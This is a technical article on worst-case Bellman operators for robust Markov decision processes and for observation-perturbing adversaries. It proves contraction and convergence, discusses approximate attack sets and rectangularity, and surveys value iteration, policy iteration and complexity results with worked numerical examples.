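# Convergence of worst-case Bellman operators and the effect of approximating the adversary's action set

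## Markov decision processes, adversaries and worst-case value

A worst-case Bellman operator is a one-step calculation used to find how badly a decision rule can perform when an adversary interferes with it. It starts with a guess at the long-run reward from each situation. It then adds the immediate reward to the discounted guess for the next situation, with the adversary choosing the allowed interference that makes this total smallest. The result becomes the next guess. For almost any set of allowed interference, repeating the calculation converges to a single answer. Whether that answer is the true worst case depends on specifying the adversary's options correctly, which is hard when the decision rule is a neural network, and on the adversary being free to choose afresh in every situation.

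Operations researchers usually study worst-case value because nobody knows the environment's probabilities exactly. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns its decision rule by trial and error, the concern is often that someone could tamper with the system's sensor readings.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of decisions made one after another in a changing environment. At each step, the decision-maker observes the state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For a shopkeeper managing stock, the state might be the number of items on the shelf, the action the size of the next order and the reward the day's profit. Customer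 demand would determine the transition probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, works with finitely many states and actions, and most of the difficulties already arise in that setting.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy gives a single action $\pi(s)$, while a randomised policy gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$. These policies are stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state, not on the time or the past.

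Rewards arrive forever, so their sum may be infinite. To prevent this, a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $0 \le \gamma < 1$. If no reward exceeds $R$, the discounted total cannot exceed $R/(1-\gamma)$. One can also interpret $1-\gamma$ as the probability, at each step, that the process stops and gives no further reward. According to Grand-Clément, the original models of the 1950s used this interpretation.

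The value function of a policy is the expected discounted reward from each starting state:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the decision-maker first takes action $a$, whatever the policy prescribes, and then follows $\pi$.

Summing an infinite series over every possible future is rarely practical. The usual route is the Bellman operator, which takes any guess $v$ at the value function and returns a new one:

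$$(T^\pi v)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the decision-maker's expected reward from playing one step and then receiving $v(s')$ as a final payoff. Starting from $v=0$, two applications give the expected reward over two steps, and $t$ applications give the expected reward over $t$ steps. The true value function is the operator's fixed point, the one function that $T^\pi$ leaves unchanged. The operator is also a contraction, which means that each application multiplies the distance between two guesses by at most a fixed factor below 1, here $\gamma$. The distance is the largest difference between the two guesses in any state. Repeated applications therefore converge to the same fixed point from any starting guess.

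An example with one state is enough to follow most of what comes later. The state always returns to itself, and $\gamma=0.9$. Action $a_1$ gives a reward of 1, $a_2$ gives 0.5 and $a_3$ gives 0. The policy takes $a_1$. Without an adversary, its value is $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=1/(1-0.9)=10$, and the fixed-point equation $v=1+0.9v$ gives the same number. The action values are 10 for $a_1$, 9.5 for $a_2$ and 9 for $a_3$, because departing from the policy once lowers the value only by the reward lost in that step.

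### An adversary that picks the transition probabilities

Transition probabilities are usually estimated from data, so they have a margin of error. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single table of probabilities $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of tables, from which an adversary picks the worst one for the decision maker. A typical set contains every table whose entries all lie within some margin of the estimated ones. The adversary need not be a real opponent, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, call it "nature". Assuming that it picks the worst table gives a guarantee that holds for every table in the set.

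Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguish a stationary model, where nature chooses once, from a time-varying model, where it may choose again at every step. The stationary model fits statistical estimation better, since the data come from one unchanging process, but the resulting game seems hard to solve. The time-varying model can be solved step by step, but its adversary may be stronger than the real uncertainty warrants. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, makes the same distinction between a static and a dynamic adversary. He proves that a stationary policy has the same worst-case value against either, provided that nature has a separate set of options for each state-action pair.

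### An adversary that changes observations

The other adversary alters the state the policy observes, without changing the environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that locates itself by GPS. The car is at $s$, but the GPS reports a nearby position $\tilde{s}$, so the car steers as if it were at $\tilde{s}$ while moving from $s$. In a robust MDP, by contrast, the decision-maker always knows the true state, but the environment behaves differently than expected, as when a robot is heavier than its designers assumed.

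An observation attack of size $\epsilon$ may replace $s$ with any $\tilde{s}$ within distance $\epsilon$ of it. Since the environment responds only to the action taken, all that matters about a false observation is which action it produces. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, therefore describe the adversary by its attack set, the set of actions that it can make the policy take in a given state:

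$$A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)=\{\pi(\tilde{s}) : \tilde{s}\text{ within }\epsilon\text{ of }s\}.$$

This definition is for a deterministic policy. Against a randomised policy, the adversary chooses among the action probabilities $\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde{s})$ that the nearby observations produce. Zhang and colleagues cover this case.

Unlike an uncertainty set, the attack set depends on the policy. If a policy responds the same way to all nearby observations, the adversary has only one option. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state environment where the policy that is best without interference earns no reward once the adversary swaps its observations, while a policy that acts at random in every state earns as much as it would without the adversary.

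An adversary with a small attack set can still cause a large loss. Liang and colleagues describe two routes home that are equally good when nobody interferes, but one runs past a bomb, so a slight deviation there is enough to cause disaster. Assessing the damage therefore requires looking at long-run rewards as well as the available actions.

In the running example, suppose the policy's input is a sensor reading whose true value is always 0. The policy takes $a_1$ for readings below 0.5, $a_2$ for readings between 0.5 and 1.5, and $a_3$ for higher readings. Nonzero readings represent states that the environment never enters. An adversary with $\epsilon=1$ can raise the reading to at most 1, so it can force $a_1$ or $a_2$ but not $a_3$. The attack set is therefore $\{a_1,a_2\}$.

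### The worst-case operators

The worst-case value of a policy is the lowest expected discounted reward that an allowed adversary can force on it. Each adversary has its own worst-case Bellman operator. When the adversary picks transition probabilities, a minimum over the uncertainty set goes in front of the ordinary update:

$$(T^\pi_{\mathcal{P}}v)(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

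If the reward also depends on the next state, it moves inside the inner sum, and the adversary then influences the immediate reward too. In an ordinary MDP, one can replace such a reward with its expected value over next states without changing which policies are best. Grand-Clément warns that this does not work in general when the transitions are uncertain.

For the observation adversary, Liang and colleagues write the update on action values:

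$$(T_{\mathrm{adv}}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}Q(s',a').$$

Here the transition probabilities are the true ones, and the minimum runs over the actions that the adversary can induce in the next state. The action $a$ on the left is given, and interference begins one step later, which is why $Q(s,a)$ makes sense even for an action outside the attack set. To include interference in the present state, one takes the smallest action value over that state's attack set:

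$$V_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)=\min_{a\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)}Q(s,a).$$

Zhang and colleagues write the update on state values and take the minimum over false observations in the current state. For a deterministic policy, the two forms give the same worst-case value. Both worst-case operators are contractions, so repeated updates with either one converge.

In the running example, the adversary forces $a_2$ at every step, so the worst-case value satisfies $v=0.5+0.9v$, which gives $v=5$. Iterating from zero produces 0.5, 0.95, 1.355 and so on, approaching 5. Each action's worst-case action value is its reward plus $0.9\times 5=4.5$.

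| Action | Reward | In the attack set? | Value without interference | Worst-case action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | yes | 10 | 5.5 |
| $a_2$ | 0.5 | yes | 9.5 | 5 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | no | 9 | 4.5 |

The worst-case value is 5, the minimum of the last column over $a_1$ and $a_2$. This minimum excludes the column's smallest number, 4.5, because the adversary cannot force the action it belongs to.

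So far the policy has been fixed. To look for the best policy against an adversary that picks transition probabilities, one uses the robust Bellman operator, in which the decision-maker maximises before the adversary minimises:

$$(T_{\mathrm{rob}}v)(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

Nilim and El Ghaoui count costs where others count rewards, so in their version the decision-maker minimises and nature maximises.

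Under observation attacks, the maximisation over policies cannot be done separately for each state, because changing the policy's action in one state changes the attack sets of all the states that the adversary can disguise as that one. Zhang and colleagues prove that sometimes no stationary policy is best in every state. For these attacks, the relevant operator is the one that evaluates a given policy.

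### Approximate sets and linked choices

For a neural network, one usually cannot list the attack set exactly, because that would require knowing the network's output at every point within $\epsilon$ of the state. One can instead approximate the set from one side. An over-approximation is a set that contains the true attack set. In the running example, $\{a_1,a_2,a_3\}$ is an over-approximation, since it includes $a_3$, which the adversary cannot force. Liang and colleagues compute such sets by bounding the network's outputs from above and below. An under-approximation is a set that the true attack set contains, such as $\{a_1\}$, which omits $a_2$. Trying a finite number of false observations and recording the resulting actions produces an under-approximation, because the adversary can force every recorded action but the search may have missed others.

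An uncertainty set may link the adversary's choices in different states. The set is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities out of each state independently of its choices for the other states. For example, suppose two states each have one unknown transition probability, $p$ and $q$. If every combination of $p$ and $q$ between 0 and 1 is possible, the set is s-rectangular. If both probabilities reflect one underlying quantity, so that $p=q$ always, the set is not s-rectangular, because fixing $p$ also fixes $q$.

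An sa-rectangular set gives the adversary more freedom, because it can choose independently for each state-action pair. In an example from Grand-Clément, action $a_1$ leads from a starting state to a good state with probability $p$ and otherwise to a bad one, while action $a_2$ leads to the good state with probability $1-p$. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. Only the transitions from the starting state are uncertain, so the set is s-rectangular. It is not sa-rectangular, because a single $p$ governs both actions and the adversary can make one worse only by making the other better. A policy that chooses each action with probability $1/2$ therefore reaches the good state half the time, whatever $p$ is. If the adversary could set the probabilities for each action separately, it would send both actions to the bad state, and randomizing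 would not help.

Dropping the links between states enlarges a non-rectangular set to its rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. With $p$ and $q$ as the axes of a graph, the linked set $p=q$ is the diagonal of the unit square, and its rectangular extension is the whole square. A worst-case Bellman operator takes the minimum separately in each state, so the links do not affect the update, and whether its limit is exact depends on whether the set is rectangular.

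### A short history

The study of adversaries in Markov decision processes goes back to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on stochastic games, in which two players jointly control the transitions. In 1973, Satia and Lave applied the idea to uncertain transition probabilities. They gave an iterative method for evaluating a policy against the worst transition probabilities in a set, though Iyengar notes that they did not show that it converges. The modern theory dates from the early 2000s, when Iyengar worked on it independently of Nilim and El Ghaoui; both journal versions appeared in 2005. Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with being first to find uncertainty sets that require little computation, and himself with recognizing that the theory depends on rectangularity, a condition he took from the economists Epstein and Schneider. Work on observation attacks grew out of a separate literature on small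 input changes that fool neural networks. Researchers had already used such changes against game-playing agents when Zhang and colleagues formalized the problem and defined a worst-case operator for it in 2020. Two years later, Liang and colleagues rewrote that operator in terms of attack sets, so that a second neural network could learn the worst-case action values from experience already collected, without training an attacker.

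## Proof that worst-case Bellman updates converge

The proof is the usual one for the ordinary Bellman operator, with one extra step for the adversary's minimum. As before, the distance $\|Q_1-Q_2\|$ between two guesses is the largest absolute difference between them at any state and action.

### The observation-attack operator

Take any two guesses $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ at the worst-case action values, apply $T_{\mathrm{adv}}$ to both, and compare the results at one state-action pair:

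$$\begin{aligned}
\big|(T_{\mathrm{adv}}Q_1)(s,a)-(T_{\mathrm{adv}}Q_2)(s,a)\big|
&=\gamma\,\Big|\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big[\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}Q_1(s',a')-\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}Q_2(s',a')\Big]\Big|\\
&\le\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Big|\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}Q_1(s',a')-\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}Q_2(s',a')\Big|\\
&\le\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}\big|Q_1(s',a')-Q_2(s',a')\big|\\
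&\le\gamma\,\|Q_1-Q_2\|.
\end{aligned}$$

The immediate reward $r(s,a)$ is the same in both updated guesses, so it cancels, which gives the first line. The second line holds because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values.

The third line is the extra step. It rests on a fact about minima: if two functions $f$ and $g$ on the same set never differ by more than $d$, then their minima do not differ by more than $d$ either. To see why, let $b$ be the action at which $g$ is smallest. Then

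$$\min f\;\le\; f(b)\;\le\; g(b)+d\;=\;\min g+d.$$

Swapping $f$ and $g$ gives $\min g\le\min f+d$. The argument holds even if the adversary prefers different actions under the two guesses.

Each maximum in the last line is at most $\|Q_1-Q_2\|$. The probabilities add up to 1, so the average over next states is also at most $\|Q_1-Q_2\|$, and multiplying by $\gamma$ gives the bound $\gamma\|Q_1-Q_2\|$. This bound holds for every state-action pair, so $\|T_{\mathrm{adv}}Q_1-T_{\mathrm{adv}}Q_2\|\le\gamma\|Q_1-Q_2\|$, which means that $T_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is a contraction. Liang and colleagues state this result as a theorem for deterministic policies. For a randomised policy, the adversary picks a false observation $\tilde s$ rather than an action, and the same fact about minima applies to the averages $\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,Q(s,a)$.

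In the running example, let $Q_1$ be the worst-case action values $(5.5,\,5,\,4.5)$ and let $Q_2$ be zero everywhere, so the distance between them is 5.5. The update leaves $Q_1$ unchanged and turns $Q_2$ into the immediate rewards $(1,\,0.5,\,0)$. The results differ by 4.5 at every action, which is below the guaranteed upper bound of $0.9\times5.5=4.95$. The distance shrinks by more than guaranteed because $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ differ most at $a_1$, while the adversary's minimum is at $a_2$.

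### Uncertain transitions, with and without a choice of policy

When the adversary picks transition probabilities, the rewards do not always cancel. The adversary may choose different probability tables for the two guesses, and if rewards depend on the next state, the expected immediate reward then differs too. Grand-Clément avoids this by comparing the two guesses under the same table before taking any minimum.

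Let $u$ and $v$ be two guesses at the value function, with $d=\|u-v\|$. Then $u\le v+d$ in every state. Fix one table $P$ and write $T^{\pi,P}$ for the ordinary Bellman operator under that table. Raising every entry of a guess by $d$ raises the result of the update by exactly $\gamma d$, so

$$(T^{\pi,P}u)(s)\le(T^{\pi,P}v)(s)+\gamma d.$$

This holds for every $P$ in the uncertainty set, and $\gamma d$ does not depend on $P$. Taking the minimum over $P$ on both sides therefore preserves the inequality:

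$$(T^{\pi}_{\mathcal P}u)(s)\le(T^{\pi}_{\mathcal P}v)(s)+\gamma d.$$

Swapping $u$ and $v$ gives the reverse bound, so the worst-case operator for a fixed policy is a contraction with factor $\gamma$.

The robust operator adds a maximum over the decision-maker's action probabilities, taken outside the minimum. The last inequality holds for every policy with the same constant $\gamma d$, so taking the maximum over $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ on both sides gives $(T_{\mathrm{rob}}u)(s)\le(T_{\mathrm{rob}}v)(s)+\gamma d$. The factor would still be $\gamma$ with further maxima and minima in any order.

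These operators are also monotone, meaning that raising the guess in every state never lowers the result in any state. Policy iteration requires this property, although convergence of the updates does not.

### Banach's theorem, the error and when to stop

Convergence follows from the contraction property by Banach's fixed-point theorem. Suppose that an operator $T$ is a contraction with factor $\gamma$ on a complete space, meaning that any sequence whose terms draw arbitrarily close together has a limit in the space. Then $T$ has exactly one fixed point $v^*$, and the sequence $v^{k+1}=Tv^k$ converges to it from any starting guess $v^0$. In a model with finitely many states and actions, a guess is a finite list of numbers, and such lists form a complete space. Bounded functions on an infinite state space also form a complete space, which is why bounded rewards matter there.

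Each update changes the guess by at most $\gamma$ times as much as the previous update did, so the sizes of the changes have a finite sum, bounded by a geometric series. The guesses therefore converge to a limit, and $T$ leaves that limit unchanged because a contraction is continuous. This fixed point is unique, because two fixed points at distance $d$ would satisfy $d\le\gamma d$, which is possible only when $d=0$.

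The rate comes from applying the contraction inequality to the current guess and the fixed point:

$$\|v^k-v^*\|=\|Tv^{k-1}-Tv^*\|\le\gamma\|v^{k-1}-v^*\|\le\dots\le\gamma^k\|v^0-v^*\|.$$

This bound involves the initial error, which one does not usually know. A practical stopping rule uses the size of the last change instead. Going from $v^{k-1}$ to $v^*$ by way of $v^k$ gives

$$\|v^k-v^*\|\le\gamma\|v^{k-1}-v^*\|\le\gamma\|v^{k-1}-v^k\|+\gamma\|v^k-v^*\|,$$

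and collecting the terms in $\|v^k-v^*\|$ leaves

$$\|v^k-v^*\|\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\|v^k-v^{k-1}\|.$$

Grand-Clément uses a similar rule that bounds the error of the guess before the last update, so its numerator has 1 in place of $\gamma$.

In the running example, the guess after $k$ updates from zero is $5(1-0.9^k)$, so the error is $5\times0.9^k$. The error is 0.0111 after 58 updates and 0.00998 after 59, so it takes 59 updates to come within 0.01. The stopping rule's error bound, which here is 9 times the last change, equals the true error at every step, so no smaller multiplier would be safe in general. The last change itself first falls below 0.01 at the 39th update, but stopping there would be too early because the guess is about 4.92 and the error is still about 0.08.

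One can also bound the number of updates in advance. By Grand-Clément's formula, an error of at most $\epsilon$ needs no more than

$$\left\lfloor\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{\|v^1-v^0\|}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}\right\rfloor+1$$

updates, which comes to 63 in the example. Most of the cost comes from the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. Cutting an error to one five-hundredth of its size takes 59 updates at $\gamma=0.9$, 619 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 6,212 at $\gamma=0.999$, if the error shrinks by exactly $\gamma$ each time. Extra precision is cheap by comparison, since each further decimal place costs a fixed number of updates, 22 or so at $\gamma=0.9$.

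### What the proof requires of the attack set

The proof for observation attacks requires only that $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ be non-empty in every state and not depend on the current guess, and that the action values attain a minimum on it.

The true attack set is never empty, because the adversary can always leave the observation unchanged, in which case the policy takes its usual action. The minimum exists when the set is finite. If it does not exist, the infimum (the greatest lower bound) can replace it, provided the guesses are bounded. We then pick an action that comes within $\delta > 0$ of the infimum, repeat the argument, and let $\delta$ shrink to zero.

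The requirement that the set stay the same is easier to violate. The fact about minima applies to two functions minimized over the same set. If the attack set depended on the guess, as it would if the policy always took the action that currently looked best, the two minima would be taken over different sets. That step of the proof would then fail, and the update need not be a contraction.

The proof also works if the true attack set is replaced with any other non-empty set. The resulting operator has its own fixed point and the same factor $\gamma$. The table shows the running example with three sets, of which only $\{a_1,a_2\}$ is the true attack set. Each run starts from a guess of 20.

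| Set in the update | First three updates | Limit | Updates to come within 0.01 of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a_1\}$ | 19, 18.1, 17.29 | 10 | 66 |
| $\{a_1,a_2\}$ | 18.5, 17.15, 15.935 | 5 | 70 |
| $\{a_1,a_2,a_3\}$ | 18, 16.2, 14.58 | 0 | 73 |

In all three rows, each change is exactly 0.9 times the one before, so we cannot tell from the sequence of guesses alone which attack set is right. The convergence of a worst-case calculation is therefore no evidence that its attack set is accurate. The stopping rule has the same limitation, because it bounds the distance to the fixed point of whichever operator we iterate.

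Grand-Clément points out that the robust operator is a contraction for any compact uncertainty set (in finite models, one that is bounded and includes its boundary), whether or not the set is rectangular, so it has a fixed point. The set need not be convex for convergence either. Rectangularity matters only for whether the fixed point is the best worst-case value.

### Value iteration

Robust value iteration repeats $v^{k+1}=T_{\mathrm{rob}}v^k$ until it meets the stopping rule. In each state, the resulting policy uses the action probabilities that attain the maximum in the update. This policy can be worse than the value estimate suggests. Grand-Clément shows that if the set is s-rectangular and the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of $v^*$, the policy's worst-case value is within $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the best. For $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is 0.18.

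In the two-action example, $a_1$ reaches the good state with probability $p$ and $a_2$ with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the policy chooses $a_1$ with probability $x$, the adversary can reduce the chance of reaching the good state to the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$, so the best choice is $x=1/2$. With $\gamma=0.9$, successive updates from zero give the starting state the values 0, 0.45, 0.45, 0.8145, ..., which approach $0.45/(1-0.81)\approx2.37$. The value rises only at every other update because a reward arrives only at every other step.

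Each update requires solving a small game in the starting state. For an s-rectangular set, there is one such game per state, in which the decision-maker chooses probabilities over actions and the adversary chooses transitions. An sa-rectangular set is easier to handle because the adversary's problem splits into one minimisation per action, and the decision-maker can take the action with the largest minimum without randomising.

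### Policy iteration

Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a decision rule exactly and improving it. We first use it to evaluate a fixed policy against an adversary. Because the policy is fixed, only the adversary makes decisions, so it faces an ordinary MDP in which it tries to minimise the reward. We start with any attack, compute the policy's value under it by solving a system of linear equations, and then switch to the attack that minimises the one-step update in every state. We repeat this until no switch lowers the value.

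In the running example, the adversary starts by doing nothing, so the policy takes $a_1$ and its value is 10. Against that value, forcing $a_1$ once gives $1+9=10$ and forcing $a_2$ once gives $0.5+9=9.5$, so the adversary switches to $a_2$. Always forcing $a_2$ has value 5. Against this new value, forcing $a_1$ once gives 5.5 and forcing $a_2$ once gives 5, so the adversary keeps $a_2$ and the process stops. It reaches the answer with no remaining error, using two exact evaluations instead of 59 updates.

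Policy iteration is at least as fast per round as value iteration from the same starting value, and monotonicity explains why. Let $v_{\text{old}}$ be the value under the current attack and let $T$ be the worst-case operator. The new attack attains the minimum in $Tv_{\text{old}}$, which is no higher than $v_{\text{old}}$ in any state. Repeating the update with the new attack held fixed can only lower the guess further, until it reaches the new attack's own value $v_{\text{new}}$. Hence

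$$v^*\le v_{\text{new}}\le Tv_{\text{old}}\le v_{\text{old}},$$

and the error after each round is at most $\gamma$ times the previous error. In practice the improvement is often much larger, as in the example.

This argument requires a single attack that attains the minimum in every state, a condition that Grand-Clément calls attainability. A rectangular set guarantees this, but a set with links between states may not. For example, if two states are linked by the constraint $p=q$ and the adversary's best choice is $p=0$ in one and $q=1$ in the other, no member of the set achieves both. Value iteration would still converge, since it uses only the two minimum values, but policy iteration would have no permitted attack to switch to.

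To find the best policy, robust policy iteration adds an outer loop. It evaluates the current policy against the worst-case adversary, switches to the action probabilities that attain the maximum in the robust update, and repeats. The worst-case values rise towards $v^*$, and the error again shrinks by at least a factor of $\gamma$ per round. But each evaluation requires solving a whole MDP, so a round takes far more computation than a round of value iteration.

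For a fixed policy, the worst-case value can also be found without iterating the operator. Grand-Clément shows that it is the largest $v$ satisfying $v\le Tv$ in every state. In the running example, the constraints are $v\le1+0.9v$ and $v\le0.5+0.9v$, which simplify to $v\le10$ and $v\le5$, so the largest solution is 5. Such constraints always describe a convex region, so standard optimisation software can find the solution. With the robust operator, the region is no longer convex because the operator includes a maximum. When an sa-rectangular set has flat faces, one can still write a linear program for the best policy, but it has a group of variables for every deterministic policy, which is 59,049 groups for 10 states and 3 actions per state.

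### How hard an exact answer is

Value iteration approximates the worst-case value. The computation needed to find it exactly depends on the shape of the uncertainty set, and two papers from 2026 settle several cases for rectangular models.

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the length of the input. For an MDP algorithm to be strongly polynomial, its number of arithmetic operations must also be at most polynomial in the number of states and actions, regardless of how many digits the probabilities and rewards have. Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor.

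Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, extend this to sa-rectangular models. They first separate the search for a policy from the evaluation of each candidate. For any compact uncertainty set, with $n$ states and $m$ actions, policy iteration needs at most on the order of

$$nm\,\frac{\log(1-\gamma)}{\log\gamma}$$

rounds. The fraction is about 22 at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 458 at $\gamma=0.99$, so the discount factor has to stay fixed for the bound to be polynomial. Each round requires one exact worst-case evaluation of a policy, and the shape of the set determines how hard that is.

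The analysis covers sets that contain every probability distribution within a given distance of an estimated one. Evaluation takes strongly polynomial time under both the $L_1$ distance, which adds up the absolute differences between probabilities, and the $L_\infty$ distance, which takes the largest absolute difference. Policy iteration for the adversary takes on the order of $n^3\log^2n$ rounds at a fixed discount factor. This bound improves an earlier one for $L_\infty$ by a factor of $n$, and the $L_1$ result is new. Together with the bound on the outer loop, it shows that the whole problem can be solved in strongly polynomial time for both distances.

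Sets based on Euclidean distance, $L_2$, can give irrational values even when the inputs are rational. This doesn't happen with $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ sets, because they have flat faces and corners, and some worst-case distribution is always at a corner. A Euclidean ball is round, and as long as no probability reaches zero, the adversary lowers the expected next value by the ball's radius times the Euclidean length of the vector of values after subtracting their mean. That length is a square root, so exact evaluation means comparing sums of square roots with a given number.

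Nobody knows how to decide efficiently whether a policy's worst-case value passes a threshold for $L_2$. Asadi and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of integers is at least a given integer, a problem in computational geometry that has been open since 1976 and has no known polynomial-time algorithm. They also prove hardness relative to the corresponding problem with $p$-th roots for every integer $p>1$. This does not rule out an efficient algorithm, but finding one for $L_2$ would also solve the square-root problem.

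In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Pérez (2026) studies polytopes, which are bounded sets with flat faces, given as lists of linear inequalities. This is the usual format in practice, and it can be far shorter than a list of corners. A cube in 20 dimensions has 40 faces but more than a million corners. For sa-rectangular polytopes, Pérez proves that evaluating a policy takes polynomial time. Deciding whether some policy achieves a given worst-case value is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time, because one can check a proposed deterministic policy by evaluating it. At a fixed discount factor, policy iteration also finds the best policy in polynomial time.

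For s-rectangular polytopes, Pérez places the same decision problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory but may take much longer than polynomial time. The best policy in these models may have to randomise, and Grand-Clément notes that its probabilities can be irrational even for simple sets, so one cannot always write the policy as a list of fractions and check it.

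| Rectangular uncertainty set | Problem | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| sa, $L_1$ or $L_\infty$ ball | Best policy, fixed $\gamma$ | Strongly polynomial | Asadi and colleagues |
| sa, $L_p$ ball, integer $p>1$ | Whether a policy's worst-case value passes a threshold | At least as hard as comparing sums of $p$-th roots | Asadi and colleagues |
| sa, polytope given by inequalities | Best policy, fixed $\gamma$ | Polynomial | Pérez |
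| sa, polytope given by inequalities | Whether some policy passes a threshold, any $\gamma$ | In NP | Pérez |
| s, polytope given by inequalities | Whether some policy passes a threshold, any $\gamma$ | In PSPACE | Pérez |

The results for a fixed discount factor don't cover the case where $\gamma$ is part of the input and may be very close to 1. Linear programming still solves ordinary MDPs in polynomial time in that case. Pérez shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for robust MDPs would also solve parity games, a family of two-player games on graphs for which researchers have long sought such an algorithm without success.

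These obstacles concern exact answers. At a fixed discount factor, the number of updates value iteration needs to come within $\epsilon$ of the worst-case value grows only logarithmically in $1/\epsilon$. Grand-Clément lists efficient methods for computing the update on $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ balls. Value iteration can therefore compute the worst-case value to six decimal places without great difficulty, even for a Euclidean uncertainty set where exact evaluation is an open problem.

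## Proof of when the limit equals the true worst case

For a fixed policy, the limit of the worst-case updates equals the true worst-case value if no allowed adversary can push the policy's value below the limit and at least one can lower it to the limit. When the adversary picks transition probabilities, the limit is a lower bound on the policy's value for every compact uncertainty set. If the set is also rectangular, some adversary reaches this bound.

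### A fixed policy against uncertain transitions

Let $v^{\pi,P}$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under one table of transition probabilities $P$, and let $v^\pi$ be the fixed point of the worst-case operator $T^\pi_{\mathcal P}$. We want to show that $v^\pi(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}v^{\pi,P}(s)$ in every state $s$.

The lower bound comes from monotonicity. Take any table $P$ in the set. Its value function is the fixed point of the ordinary operator $T^{\pi,P}$, and a minimum over the whole set is no higher than the result for one member, so

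$$v^{\pi,P}=T^{\pi,P}v^{\pi,P}\;\ge\;T^\pi_{\mathcal P}v^{\pi,P}.$$

Applying the monotone operator $T^\pi_{\mathcal P}$ to both sides preserves the inequality. Repeating this gives a nonincreasing sequence that converges to $v^\pi$. So $v^{\pi,P}\ge v^\pi$ in every state, for every table the adversary can pick.

To reach the bound, the adversary needs one table $P^\circ$ that attains the minimum in every state of the update of $v^\pi$. This is the attainability condition that policy iteration required. A compact s-rectangular set satisfies it, because the adversary can combine its worst choices for the separate states into one allowed table. Then

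$$T^{\pi,P^\circ}v^\pi=T^\pi_{\mathcal P}v^\pi=v^\pi.$$

So $v^\pi$ is a fixed point of the ordinary operator under $P^\circ$. That operator has only one fixed point, the policy's value under $P^\circ$, so $v^\pi=v^{\pi,P^\circ}$.

Grand-Clément reaches the same result through the adversary's own MDP, the one that policy iteration solves when the policy is fixed.

| | Original process | Adversary's process |
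|---|---|---|
| States | $s$ | the same |
| Choice in state $s$ | an action $a$ | transitions $P_s$, which give a distribution over next states for every action |
| Reward | $r(s,a)$ | minus the policy's expected reward in $s$ |
| Probability of moving to $s'$ | $P(s'\mid s,a)$ | $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)P_s(s'\mid a)$ |

A deterministic stationary rule for the adversary assigns one $P_s$ to each state. If the set is s-rectangular, these rules are exactly the tables in $\mathcal P$. The adversary's value under a rule is minus the policy's value under the corresponding table, so maximising the adversary's value minimises the policy's.

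By standard results for ordinary MDPs, the adversary has one rule that is best from every starting state, and neither memory nor randomisation improves on it. A stationary policy therefore has the same worst-case value against static and dynamic adversaries, as in Iyengar's result for sa-rectangular sets.

In the example, action $a_1$ leads to the good state with probability $p$ and $a_2$ with probability $1-p$. A policy that takes $a_1$ with probability 0.7 reaches the good state with probability $0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$, which the adversary minimizes by setting $p=0$. If the policy reaches the good state with probability $c$ on each visit to the starting state, then with $\gamma=0.9$ the starting state has value $0.9c/(1-0.81)$, which is about 1.42 for $c=0.3$.

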